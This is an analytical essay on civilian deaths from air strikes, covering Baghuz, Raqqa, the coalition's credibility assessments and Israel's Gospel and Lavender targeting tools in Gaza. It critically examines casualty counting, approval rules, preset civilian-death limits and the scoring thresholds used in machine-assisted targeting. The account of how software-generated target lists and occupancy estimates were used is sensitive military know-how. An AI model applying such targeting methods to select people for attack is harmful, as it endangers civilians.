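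The counts of the dead are also hard to reconcile. Philipps reports figures that the military gave the Times, and Middle East Eye's *US: Pentagon rejects claims it hid civilian casualties in 2019 Syria strike* gives those from the review:

| Count | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Status unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military, 2021 | 16 | 4 | About 60 |
| Garrett's review, 2022 | 52 | 4 | None listed |

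The review also counted 15 wounded civilians, all of them women or children. Between the two counts, the total number of deaths fell from about 80 to 56, and the number of fighters among the dead more than tripled. The number of civilian deaths did not change, so the review counted none of the people whose status had been unclear as civilians. One of the 52 fighters was a child. The published summary does not explain how the reviewers identified the fighters.

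Military lawyers told Philipps that anyone staff can't positively identify as an enemy counts as a civilian. By that standard, the 2021 figures would mean about 64 civilian deaths. The Pentagon's manual did not treat this presumption as a legal duty until 2023. Women and older children in the camp may have been armed, so the video from Qatar doesn't show how many people were civilians, but people lying wrapped in blankets are unlikely to have been attacking anyone. Airwars found local estimates of 20 to 100 civilians killed in what appears to be the same strike, though it gives the date as 13 March.

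### The lawyer's complaint and the review

Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer in the operations centre, saw the video and told people to preserve the evidence. He thought the strike might be a war crime and asked the Air Force's criminal investigators to look into it. Philipps paraphrases their reply as saying that they usually took on such cases only when there was a lot of public attention. Staff then went to the Defense Department's inspector general, where an investigator named Gene Tate decided that the matter probably belonged with criminal authorities. He could not get any of them to act. Korsak eventually wrote to Congress. (He declined to speak to Philipps, who reconstructed the story from other sources.)

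Garrett's committee of 20 people examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. It found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement. Garrett wrote that the commander had taken steps to protect civilians but "through no fault of his own" had relied on data that was not fully accurate. He also agreed with the inspector general's office that a complaint to its hotline in August 2019 was unsubstantiated.

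Garrett was more critical of what happened after the strike. Units had missed deadlines for assessing and investigating the deaths, and nobody had completed the steps needed to include the case in the Pentagon's reports to Congress. The case was still open in May 2022. Garrett found no intent to conceal anything. Common Dreams (2022) quotes a critic who said the "worker bees involved" believed there had been no reporting at all, not merely a delay. Philipps likewise says that the strike never existed in official records. That seems too strong if Garrett is right that staff reported possible civilian deaths immediately and that investigators later filed a report.

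The Pentagon disciplined nobody. CIVIC (2022), a group that works to protect civilians in war, asked the Pentagon to publish the full review. Without it, outsiders can't check the evidence behind Garrett's finding on the commander.

His legal reasoning resembles Isler's after al-Jadida. Both judged an officer by what he knew and found that he had reasonably believed no civilians were there. At Baghuz, though, other Americans apparently had a better picture of the same ground during the strike, but they could not warn the commander because they did not know it was coming. A call to Qatar would have taken a few minutes, which is a long time for soldiers under fire but not for soldiers whose attackers had withdrawn. Garrett recommended reviewing command relationships and improving command systems, so he may have seen a similar problem.

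### Raqqa and the case for not waiting

The strongest argument for quick strikes comes from larger battles such as Raqqa, which the SDF fought to capture from ISIS in 2017. RAND studied the battle at the Pentagon's request and interviewed more than 80 people, including commanders, pilots, aid workers and journalists. ISIS had dug tunnels, hung canopies over the streets to block the view from the air, planted explosives and forced civilians into front-line positions. SDF fighters called for air strikes when snipers pinned them down, and planners often had only minutes to assess the target and look for civilians.

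The vast majority of the air strikes were dynamic. Planners had few sources inside the city, and drones could not detect families in basements. The SDF, which was losing men, often preferred having a whole building destroyed to searching it for one sniper. The fighting damaged or destroyed an estimated 11,000 buildings.

RAND did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war. As Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports, it found that the Defense Department had followed policies stricter than the law requires. Its criticism was mostly of decisions that commanders and political leaders had made before anyone called for a strike:

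- The coalition surrounded the city in order to annihilate ISIS rather than drive it out, which made it much harder for civilians to escape.
- It had not done enough to weaken ISIS positions with precise strikes before the battle, so fighters could fall back and regroup in crowded districts.
- It relied on air power and a small American ground force, which reduced the risk to US troops but increased the risk to civilians.

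The second criticism is an argument for more bombing, at least early on. Strikes before the battle would also have endangered civilians, but planners could have watched the buildings for days and chosen when to strike. They might not have found enough targets, given how little they knew about the city.

Encirclement is the clearest example of a choice that created later emergencies. Fighters who could not escape had strong reason to defend each street, and the families trapped with them were nearby whenever the SDF called for help. By then, a slower review might have led to SDF deaths, and a strike cell could do little about the earlier decision to encircle the fighters.

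Some people defended Talon Anvil to Philipps in broader terms. They said it was extremely aggressive but helped drive a brutal occupier out of Syria in four years. A more careful campaign might have taken eight, and ISIS could have harmed more people in the meantime. This may be true of strikes that broke up attacks or opened a street for the SDF. The argument is harder to apply to Karama, where the SDF was not due for a week and the crew had asked for two hours.

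More American troops near the front might have helped by checking some targets from the ground. The official limit for Syria was 500, but commanders could exceed it and had about 2,000 there by the end of the battle, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as 'Cautionary Tale'* (Tritten, 2022). US forces carried out about 95 percent of the air strikes and all the artillery strikes, while the SDF did most of the street fighting. Sending in more Americans would have put more of them at risk, which Washington had wanted to avoid from the start.

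## How the coalition assessed reports of civilian deaths

Every official figure for civilian deaths in the war against ISIS came from one procedure, the credibility assessment. When somebody reported that a coalition strike had killed civilians, staff judged whether a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. If they concluded that it had, the coalition called the report credible and added any deaths to its total. Otherwise it called the report non-credible and normally closed the case. Some reports came from the coalition's own staff, but more came from news outlets, social media and groups such as Airwars.

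The coalition completed at least 2,866 assessments and usually published about a sentence on each. Azmat Khan of The New York Times obtained 1,311 of the assessment files through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints her articles about the files.

### A family in Zanjili

One source told a news agency, Yaqein, that coalition air strikes on 25 May 2017 had hit a house in Zanjili, a district of west Mosul, and killed a mother and her five children. Airwars recorded the claim. The *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR) for Allegation CJTF 1521* (2018), from the coalition's headquarters, CJTF-OIR, describes how coalition staff assessed it. The officer who wrote the report finished it on 21 January 2018, almost eight months after the reported deaths.

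After an initial check turned up a possible match, the officer searched the records of the Erbil strike cell. It had held target engagement authority for 7 strikes that day, made up of 34 engagements, or separate attacks. The officer sorted them like this:

| Attacks on 25 May 2017 | Number | Examined further? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside Mosul | 1 | No |
| Elsewhere in Mosul | 21 | No |
| Artillery shells fired to light up the ground | 2 | No |
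| Bombs dropped to crater roads in Zanjili | 4 | No |
| Attacks on buildings in Zanjili | 6 | Yes |

Some of these exclusions were better justified than others. The officer dropped the possible match from the initial check because it was outside Zanjili, although a witness could easily be wrong about where a district ends. The officer also excluded the bombs aimed at roads because their targets weren't buildings, but a bomb that craters a road can damage the house beside it.

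For the six remaining attacks, the officer looked for a collateral damage estimate, chat messages, video and a damage assessment. The officer could not readily find an estimate for five of them. The sixth was a planned strike with six homes within reach of the blast, and staff had watched the target for more than 90 minutes without seeing any sign of civilians. There was less evidence for the other five. Two had about eight seconds of video before the bomb landed, and one had only photographs. In another, a drone crew had seen armed men enter a building before an aircraft completely destroyed it. Staff recorded 11 dead fighters there, but the officer did not explain how they were counted.

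The officer concluded that each of the six attacks had more likely than not harmed no civilians. The overall finding was more modest, that there was too little evidence to corroborate the report. The difference matters because eight seconds of video in which nobody moves would look the same whether the house was empty or had a family in the back room.

Judging the attacks one by one creates another problem. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that any given one of the six had killed the family. Each attack would pass the test easily, yet the chance that one of the six was responsible would be 60 percent. (The 10 percent is invented.)

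None of this shows that the coalition killed them. The report had a single source, who also described heavy shelling, and other forces were fighting in the city. The fairest answer may have been that nobody could tell. But after a legal review, which censors have blacked out, the deciding general received a form with only three choices. He could find the report credible and order an investigation, find it credible but decide that an investigation would reveal nothing more, or find it not credible and take no further action.

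### How a true report could fail

Staff searched the strike logs early in an assessment, and many cases ended there. Captain Chris Umphres, who assessed reports at the air base in Qatar, said the coalition had "100 percent accountability" for where it had used its weapons. Khan and Gopal (2018), in *The human tragedies of ‘precision’ bombings*, submitted coordinates for the coalition to check and found that this was not always true. In her later study of the files, Khan found that numerous logs were incomplete or wrong, and that the coalition often knew it. More than half of the non-credible reports failed because staff found no matching strike, or found too many possible matches and too little detail to choose between them. The coalition could therefore judge an accurate report of deaths non-credible if nobody had logged the strike properly.

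Vague locations also made reports hard to check. People who survive a bombing usually know the street but not the grid reference. The location on the Zanjili file was the centre of the district. The coalition closed about a quarter of the reports it judged non-credible without a fuller review because they lacked details such as a specific place or a 48-hour period. In January 2017 an officer checking a report of a strike on a funeral in west Mosul searched for strikes near the closest cemetery and found none. The mourners had gathered at the dead man's home, as a video attached to the report indicated. Khan found that 11 people had died there.

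The coalition made it hard for outsiders to supply the missing details, because its announcements often gave a strike's location only as "near Mosul". By late 2020 it had given Airwars coordinates for the incidents it acknowledged, and Al Jazeera's *US military releases data on civilian harm in war on ISIL* reports that these let Airwars locate 341 of them accurately.

Even when staff found the right strike, they often relied on video that was unlikely to show the dead. On 6 January 2017 the coalition bombed what it believed was a headquarters for foreign fighters in Zerai, a district of east Mosul. Planners had prepared the strike in advance and expected no civilian casualties, but it killed 16 civilians, including three of Rafi Al Iraqi's children. The coalition rejected the report because 82 seconds of video after the strike showed no dead or injured civilians. But people killed indoors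 lie under the rubble, and rescuers often waited before approaching in case a second bomb followed. The coalition acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of inquiries from the Times.

A visit to the house could have settled the Zerai case much sooner. But in the 1,311 files, Khan found only one visit to a strike site and two cases in which investigators had interviewed survivors or witnesses. Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, replied that investigators might be unable to reach people in hostile territory. That explains why they didn't visit Zanjili in May 2017, but it is much less convincing for January 2018, when Iraqi forces had held the whole city for six months. Isler's team had even examined the ruins in al-Jadida during the battle.

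The coalition had better grounds for some rejections. In March 2017 residents and news outlets reported that the bombing of a house in al-Farouk, also in west Mosul, had killed 19 to 24 civilians, most of them from one family. CJTF-OIR's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR) for Allegation 225/17* (2018) covers three strikes in the district that day, on a suspected car bomb, a mortar and a team with a recoilless rifle. The officer found that two of the strikes had used direct-fire weapons that couldn't bring down a house, and that all three were too far from the reported deaths. Those strikes are therefore unlikely to have killed the family, but the coalition could still have been responsible if a fourth strike was missing from the log.

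Misidentification was especially hard to detect. In February 2017 the military's own video analysts reported a possible civilian casualty after a strike on an ISIS drone-launching site in south-west Mosul, having noticed a man in a ruined building beside the target. CJFLCC-OIR's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report (CCAR)* (2017), a file from the coalition's land command, records that their report was rejected because the officer who approved the strike had already judged the men there to be fighters, and nobody had told the drone's operators this.

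The officer may well have been right, since staff had watched men at the site retrieve a drone that afternoon. But assessors who rely on the approving officer's identification can't tell when it was wrong. Only 4 percent of cases in the files Khan obtained were attributed to misidentification, but it was a major factor in 17 percent of cases at the sites she visited.

### 207 out of 218

In November and December 2016 the coalition received 16 and 12 new reports, according to CJTF-OIR. The battle for west Mosul and a large batch of older reports from Airwars then created a backlog. CJTF-OIR's *CJTF–OIR for July 6, 2017* (2017) shows staff starting on 222 of those older reports at once. By the end of 2017 they were closing cases faster, but accepting fewer of them:

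| Monthly report | Assessments completed | Credible | Deaths accepted | Reports still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published July 2017 | 141 | 27 (19%) | 119 | 180 |
| For August 2017 | 185 | 14 (8%) | 50 | 350 |
| For December 2017 | 218 | 6 (3%) | 13 | 406 |

The December figures come from CJTF-OIR's *Monthly Civilian Casualty Report* (2018). Of the other 212 reports that month, staff found 207 non-credible and five to be duplicates. They were finishing about seven assessments a day. The share of reports found credible may have fallen because staff had become hastier or because the old reports in the backlog were weaker. The published lists don't show which, because for most reports they give only one of three stock reasons: no strike in the area, too little detail, or not enough evidence on video.

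In the same release, the coalition explained that "non-credible" often meant a lack of evidence. It said it did not intend the term to deny that civilians might have died or to question the honesty of whoever reported the deaths. The definition is reasonable, but it means a total based only on credible reports should be read as a minimum.

### Two totals for the same war

The coalition has confirmed 1,475 civilian deaths in 368 incidents. Airwars estimates 8,264 to 13,360, roughly six to nine times as many (*U.S.-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*). For the battle of Raqqa alone, Amnesty International and Airwars counted at least 1,600 civilian deaths, more than ten times the American figure at the time (The Intercept, *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1,600 Civilians*, 2019).

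The coalition begins with its own records and accepts a death if it can connect that death to a strike. Airwars begins with reports from local people, news outlets and social media, then grades each incident by the quality of the reporting and the likelihood that the coalition was responsible. Its main estimate includes only incidents that the coalition has confirmed or whose reporting Airwars judges "fair". If it included every death that local sources have blamed on the coalition, the estimate would be 19,233 to 29,841.

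| Airwars grade | Reported civilian deaths | In the main estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or fair | 8,264–13,360 | Yes |
| Weak | 2,397–2,821 | No |
| Contested | 7,879–12,584 | No |
| Discounted | 693–1,076 | No |

Airwars generally grades a claim as weak if it has a single source, and as contested if more than one force may have been responsible. Its main estimate might therefore also have excluded the Zanjili report. The estimate can be too high if several outlets repeat one mistaken story, or too low if nobody survived to report the deaths. The coalition's method is less likely than Airwars's to count deaths that never happened, but it misses many more real ones.

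### Going from house to house

In 2016 and 2017 Khan and Gopal tried to measure how often air strikes killed civilians. This required visiting strike sites whether or not anyone had complained. They chose three areas that Iraqi forces had recaptured, which were the centre of Qaiyara, the town of Shura, and the Aden district of east Mosul. They went street by street and compared satellite pictures from before and after to find every damaged building. They left out buildings that residents had demolished, sometimes in revenge against ISIS. They told Airwars that they had interviewed hundreds of witnesses, searched rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS, and checked each reported death with health officials, security forces or local administrators.

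In their survey, Khan and Gopal found 103 air strikes. About one in five had killed civilians, for a total of 75 deaths, none of which the coalition had acknowledged. At the time, the coalition accepted that 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157 (Democracy Now! (2017)). The survey's rate was 31 times as high. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target nearby.

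The figure of 31 comes from comparing different kinds of strike. The survey covered built-up areas, whereas the coalition's total of 14,000 included strikes in open country, where few civilians would have been present. The survey's rate of one in five therefore cannot be applied to the whole war. The sample also included some Iraqi air strikes, although Khan said the rate was the same for strikes identified as the coalition's.

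The absence of any acknowledged deaths is much harder to explain away. Of the 75 people, 21 died in strikes within 50 metres of one that the coalition had logged. The survey's count was probably too low, because it excluded west Mosul, where the fighting was worse, and the families of ISIS members, who had fled or were in camps. Gopal also thought the coalition had better informants in the surveyed areas than in western Iraq.

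In later research, Khan tested the coalition's assessments. Of the 1,311 files, 216 concerned reports that the coalition had found credible. She visited the sites of 60 credible cases in Iraq and Syria and about three dozen others, and found survivors or witnesses at 35 of the credible ones. She gave no advance notice of her visits and began with general questions to avoid suggesting details.

The official tolls roughly matched outside reporting where journalists or aid groups had investigated on the ground. In the other credible cases, Khan found nearly twice as many deaths as the coalition had accepted. At Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, the coalition estimated that a strike in July 2016 had killed 7 to 24 civilians among ISIS fighters. Khan collected names and counted more than 120 dead. The villagers had been sheltering in four houses on the edge of the hamlet, as they had every night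 for a month.

### The coalition's objections

The coalition objected mainly that outsiders lacked its information. Journalists and Airwars could not see the strike logs, the intelligence or most of the video, and they often could not tell whose bomb had hit a building. In September 2017, Townsend published a reply to Airwars disputing its assessments of civilian deaths in Raqqa. In 2018, the coalition defended its work as transparent and said it had reopened cases when it received new evidence (Department of Defense).

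The point about attribution is fair, and Airwars' own grading reflects it, since contested incidents are the largest group it leaves out. The coalition also reopened cases, including Zerai. But outsiders often had better evidence about who had died. In Khan's files, about 37 percent of the reports that the coalition found credible came from investigations on the ground by journalists or aid groups.

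The coalition also made little use of the evidence that Khan and Gopal offered. More than a month before they published their survey, they sent the coalition names, photographs, satellite pictures and contact details for witnesses to deaths near logged strikes. They told Airwars that three weeks after publication they still had no reply about any of those deaths.

Coalition figures also made civilian harm look rare by comparing credible reports with the total number of engagements. According to the Department of Defense, the coalition had carried out 53,948 engagements by August 2017 and found 178 reports credible, about one for every 300 engagements. Calculating the rate this way counts every engagement without a credible report as harmless, including those for which staff had rejected a report for lack of detail and those that nobody had survived to report.

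### What approving officers could learn

An officer who approves strikes needs to know how often earlier ones killed civilians. An officer who had approved 157 strikes would expect one of them to have killed civilians at the coalition's rate, and about 31 at the survey's rate. An officer who believes the coalition's figure has little reason to ask for another hour of video or to question the staff's estimates.

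In April 2016, after 20 months of bombing, the Pentagon was reporting that American air strikes had killed 25,000 ISIS fighters and 21 civilians. That month, Colonel Warren said that delegating approval would not lead to more civilian casualties. The low civilian count made his claim easy to believe, but it is not publicly known whether commanders relied on the count when they decided to delegate.

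The lessons from these assessments also came late. Gopal told Airwars that he saw more strikes killing civilians in east Mosul within about two weeks of the rule change in December 2016. This was only his impression, but the coalition could hardly have confirmed or refuted it in time using its procedure. Staff took nearly a year to assess the al-Farouk report, finishing long after the battle had ended.

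Prompt feedback could change behaviour. Staff assessed the strike on the drone-launching site within three weeks, and reminded controllers to tell drone crews whom the approving officer had identified as fighters. After al-Jadida, where the deaths were too numerous to overlook, officials promised fewer air strikes. With a higher official count, commanders would at least have known how many civilians were dying, though not all would have become more cautious, since some might have thought that defeating ISIS justified the deaths.

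The files were also badly suited to finding patterns, because the forms had no boxes for particular causes of error. Only a quarter of the credible cases led to any further review, recommendation or lesson, and staff recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 percent. None of the files Khan received recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. A former senior official in the campaign told her that the procedures gave the people involved a "psychological veneer", because they could say they had followed the process.

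### The reviews and the Pentagon's new programme

In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff examined civilian deaths from strikes in the Middle East and Africa between 2015 and 2017. The reviewers found that commands did not consistently tell their subordinates what had caused a civilian death. Just Security observed that the review didn't resolve the gap between official and independent counts. Lawrence Lewis, one of the researchers, told Khan that almost all of his attempt to analyse the assessments together had been cut from the report. The final version relied mainly on interviews with the officers who did the assessments. Those officers had noticed that people often walked into the target area after a crew had fired, but they were less likely to notice misidentified targets, because the files rarely recorded misidentifications.

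The Pentagon's inspector general completed a classified evaluation of targeting policy in May 2021. In the redacted version, the inspector general noted omissions but judged the process sound. That judgment may be fair for the written rules, which were detailed. It is less reassuring about the results, because the department could not tell how well the rules worked without reliable information on whom the strikes had killed.

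Congress had meanwhile ordered an independent assessment of the department's policies on civilian casualties, and RAND carried it out. The report appeared in January 2022 as McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*. They concluded that the department was "not adequately organized, trained, or equipped" to deal with civilian harm, in a passage that Frontline quotes. (Lewis was among the researchers, so the report is not wholly independent of his earlier criticism.)

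RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes how this affected the people doing the assessments. Each command kept its data in its own spreadsheets. In one case a damage assessment was on a classified network that the reviewers couldn't use, and in another an official had to fly to a different country to watch the video. One officer knew that data was missing but could not say how much. The Zanjili file may therefore contain only eight seconds of video because the officer could find no more, even if more had been recorded.

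RAND's study of the battle of Raqqa followed in March. Military Times reported that the study found avoidable harm even though the department had complied with its policies.

In January 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told his staff to draw up a plan, which the Pentagon published that August as the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It created a centre to collect and teach lessons from past operations, and provided for specialists to work in the commands that run wars. It also called for a common system for civilian harm data, better information about where civilians live and move, and measures to stop staff from seeing only what they expect to see. In December 2023 the department issued Instruction 3000.17, which made the work standing policy and assigned responsibility for it.

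These measures addressed several of the faults in the files. A shared database would make it easier to find a missing video, and a specialist might know that a funeral in Mosul takes place at home. Neither would lengthen surveillance before a strike unless commanders made time for it. The department had little chance to test the programme in a large air campaign before it began cutting the programme's staff.

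## Gaza from 2023: machine-generated target lists and preset casualty limits

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas crossed from Gaza into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. By 10 November it had struck 15,000 targets, according to military figures in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published that month by the Israeli-Palestinian news website +972 Magazine. That is about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in the 11-day war of 2021 and at most 122 a day in 2014. More than 15,000 Palestinians died in the first two months. By 2026 the Gaza Health Ministry's death count, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had passed 73,000, according to PBS's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*.

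Intelligence officers told +972 that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of worthwhile targets within three weeks. In 2023 it used up much of its list of researched targets within days, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a *New York Times* investigation (Kingsley, 2024). But the military now had software that could suggest new targets quickly, and an order issued on the first day of the war let officers approve strikes on far more people and places, with far more civilians nearby.

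### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other physical objects. In a statement on their software (IDF 2024, updated in October 2026), the Israel Defense Forces say that the Gospel combines data from separate databases and suggests objects that may have a link to an armed group. They first used it in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 its new "machine" produced 100 a day. He was describing a unit of several hundred people as well as their software, so the increase was not due to the software alone.

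According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the Lavender program gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. It learns the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and searches for the same traits in everyone else. Staff choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target, so lowering it produces more names. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerts an officer when a listed person enters the family home.

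The IDF calls Lavender a database that cross-references existing intelligence. Kingsley's sources also describe it as a database, containing suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. The IDF also told *The Guardian* that it does not use artificial intelligence that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". However, in a 2023 lecture, the head of an Israeli military AI centre, whom +972 identifies as "Col. Yoav", described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He may have been describing a system other than Lavender, but his account is still hard to reconcile with the IDF's later denial, which was not limited to Lavender.

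On paper, people must make several decisions before a machine-suggested target is bombed. An analyst must examine the evidence and identify the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal and other advice. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, says the tools are used very early in this process and that lawyers reject some targets. The main dispute is over how much work people did at each stage.

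### What six officers told +972

+972's account of Lavender relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war. *The Guardian* also published their claims, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with *The Guardian*, so the second report does not independently confirm the first.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 percent had a link to Hamas. The military then let officers rely on Lavender alone to identify junior militants. Four of the six said it had marked about 37,000 people as potential targets at the list's peak. This figure is not a count of approved strikes or of people killed.

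If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That is less than 0.2 percent of Gaza's 2.3 million people, so a system can make that many mistakes and still classify nearly all civilians correctly. The true number may have been higher, since one officer said staff lowered the required score on days when they ran short of targets. With the lower score, Lavender began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers.

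The claim about "20 seconds" comes from one officer, whom +972 calls B. He said he spent about that long on each name, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Staff still had to consider the expected civilian deaths before a strike, so this check was only part of the review. But it was unlikely to catch the mistake B. said was most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

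B. trusted the statistics more than the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That worry is reasonable, and nobody has published an error rate for human analysts in the same weeks. Another officer argued that there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant. But hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets, and if 200 of them had spent 12 hours a day on these checks, they could have given each of the 37,000 names an hour in just over two weeks. Staff could have checked whether a man belonged to Hamas before he got home, even if he might be there only briefly.

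The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it had mostly ended by the time the military approved the unchecked use of Lavender. Another said that the target list expanded to everyone Lavender had marked only after Israeli brigades entered Gaza. They may have been describing different units.

Kingsley's reporting makes this more likely. At least eight officers told the *Times* that checks varied between units. Some units required officers to overhear a person talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. In others, according to three officers, a listing in Lavender was enough. Those three may include some of +972's sources, since both groups are anonymous.

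### The order of 7 October

The evidence for the change in approval rules is firmer. The *Times* interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped vet, approve or carry out strikes. Its reporters also reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers familiar with their contents. Most of these people were also anonymous, but the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed.

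At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the high command gave mid-ranking officers authority to approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. They could use it against even the lowest-ranking fighters. The limits changed several times:

| Period | Expected civilian deaths allowed |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| From 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike |
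| 8 to 10 October | Also a total of 500 a day for all strikes |
| From 5 November | Special permission needed above 10, if the target was a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to troops |
| By late January 2024 | Special permission needed for nearly all strikes above 10, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders |

Mimran told *The Washington Post*, in an investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted, that the limit was even stricter in 2014, when the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. +972's sources said the limit for a junior militant in 2023 was 15 or 20 civilian deaths, although B. said it briefly fell to five after the first week. That drop does not match the orders Kingsley describes. +972 also quotes Peter Gersten, an American general who served in the war against ISIS, as saying that the limit for a low-level commander in that war was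 typically zero. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command.

Under the October order, Israeli officers needed a senior commander's approval only if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or clinic, and they regularly got that approval. Four officers told the *Times* that senior generals, and sometimes political leaders, occasionally approved strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered more than 100 civilians. Three of them said that one of these strikes targeted Ibrahim Biari, and Airwars estimates that it killed at least 125 other people.

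The daily limit of 500 expected deaths was potentially much tighter than the limit of 20 per strike. Twenty-five strikes at the per-strike maximum would have reached it. Israel was hitting more than 500 targets a day that week, so the average estimate would have had to stay below one death per target. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, warned that officers might treat the daily limit as a quota. The military called it a precaution but removed it after two days. After that, as under Rumsfeld's rule in 2003, nothing limited the total expected deaths from strikes that each stayed below the threshold.

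A senior officer told the *Times* that the leadership changed the rules because it thought Israel's existence was at stake and also feared an invasion from Lebanon. This is a serious reason for accepting more risk in strikes on rocket crews or fighters still inside Israel, but a weaker one for killing a junior militant at home with his family, and it weakened further as the immediate danger passed.

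### Counting people by their phones

A casualty limit of 20 protects people only if officers know roughly how many are in the building. In the most careful cases, officers hacked the target's phone to hear who was nearby, or spent more than an hour tracing the building's other residents. Early in the war, they often lacked time for these checks when the target was a low-ranking militant.

Instead, 17 soldiers and officials said, staff routinely used a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels to estimate how many residents remained. Officers then assumed that people had left a particular building at the same rate as the surrounding area:

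*expected occupants = prewar residents of the building × share of the sector's residents still there*

On 16 November an Israeli strike, which the military said was aimed at a tunnel, hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, but relatives had since moved in. Two surviving brothers said 52 people were inside, of whom at least 42 died. If phone use in the district had fallen by 80 percent (an invented figure), the model would have predicted about three occupants. Phone service had failed across Gaza several hours before the strike, so even tracing the residents' handsets might have suggested that the house was empty.

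An estimate could also be hours old by the time of the strike. In mid-November the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the bomb killed two women.

American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from November on. Israeli Air Force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance, but this had little effect for at least several weeks. Reviews after strikes rarely counted the civilian dead, so officers could not tell how wrong the model was. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) also used some evidence from outside these interviews, including personal data on Gaza residents that the military had put online, apparently by mistake. It concluded that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data.

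### The Israeli military's response

The IDF rejects the claim that software chose whom to bomb. It describes the Gospel and Lavender as tools that help analysts find relevant information and make fewer errors, and says a person's inclusion in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for an attack. It says commanders must take feasible precautions and use all reasonably available information to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for "each specific strike, and not categorically". The IDF adds that Hamas hides fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools, a practice that +972's sources partly confirmed.

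Its answers to the main claims are uneven:

| Claim | Evidence for it | IDF position |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people marked as targets | Four unnamed officers | Denies that such a kill list existed |
| About 10 percent of names were errors | Unnamed officers, describing an internal check | Says the tools reduce errors, but gives no rate |
| About 20 seconds per name | One unnamed officer | Says an analyst must examine each target independently, but gives no time |
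| Some units relied on Lavender alone | Three officers interviewed by the *Times*, and +972's sources | Denies that this was policy and says superiors would have overruled it |
| Up to 20 civilian deaths per strike | Orders that the *Times* checked with officers | Acknowledges changed rules, but says its methods were lawful |
| Only unguided bombs used on junior militants | Three unnamed officers | Says most munitions were guided and pilots could drop the others precisely |

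Many of these answers describe what the regulations require, while the officers described what people did. Both can be accurate, as in 1999, when Clark's lawyers reviewed every target and planners still thought many of them pointless. The IDF itself had promoted the Gospel in November 2023 as a way to "produce targets at a fast pace". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the tools did more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the systems.

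### The software or the approval rules?

The 2021 war is a rough test of the software's effect, since Israel was not then trying to destroy Hamas. The Gospel was already in use, yet Israel struck fewer targets a day than in its 2012 campaign and still ran short of worthwhile ones. According to a security official who worked on earlier operations, the military did not regularly mark junior Hamas members' homes for bombing at the time. Faster analysis could not add those homes to the target list while the rules excluded them.

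Shaldan al-Najjar's case shows the effect of the rules more clearly. He was a senior Islamic Jihad commander whom Israel had already tried to kill in 2014, so it did not need Lavender to identify him. Before the 2014 strike, the military telephoned his neighbours and fired a small warning projectile at the roof, and everyone escaped, including him. The order of 7 October 2023 made such warnings optional. Three days later a one-ton bomb hit the house without warning, killing al-Najjar and 20 members of his family. Software may have helped to locate him that evening, but the limit on how many relatives could die with him came from the rules.

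B.'s own experience also suggests this. Although Lavender's list had not become any shorter, he said strikes became "really difficult" when the limit fell to five, because whole families were at home.

The software mattered more once the prepared targets had run out. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, and there were too many intercepted calls for officers to follow by hand. Permission to bomb thousands of these men would have been of limited use if analysts could not find them, so the software probably helped sustain a rate of bombing that the old target list could not have supported.

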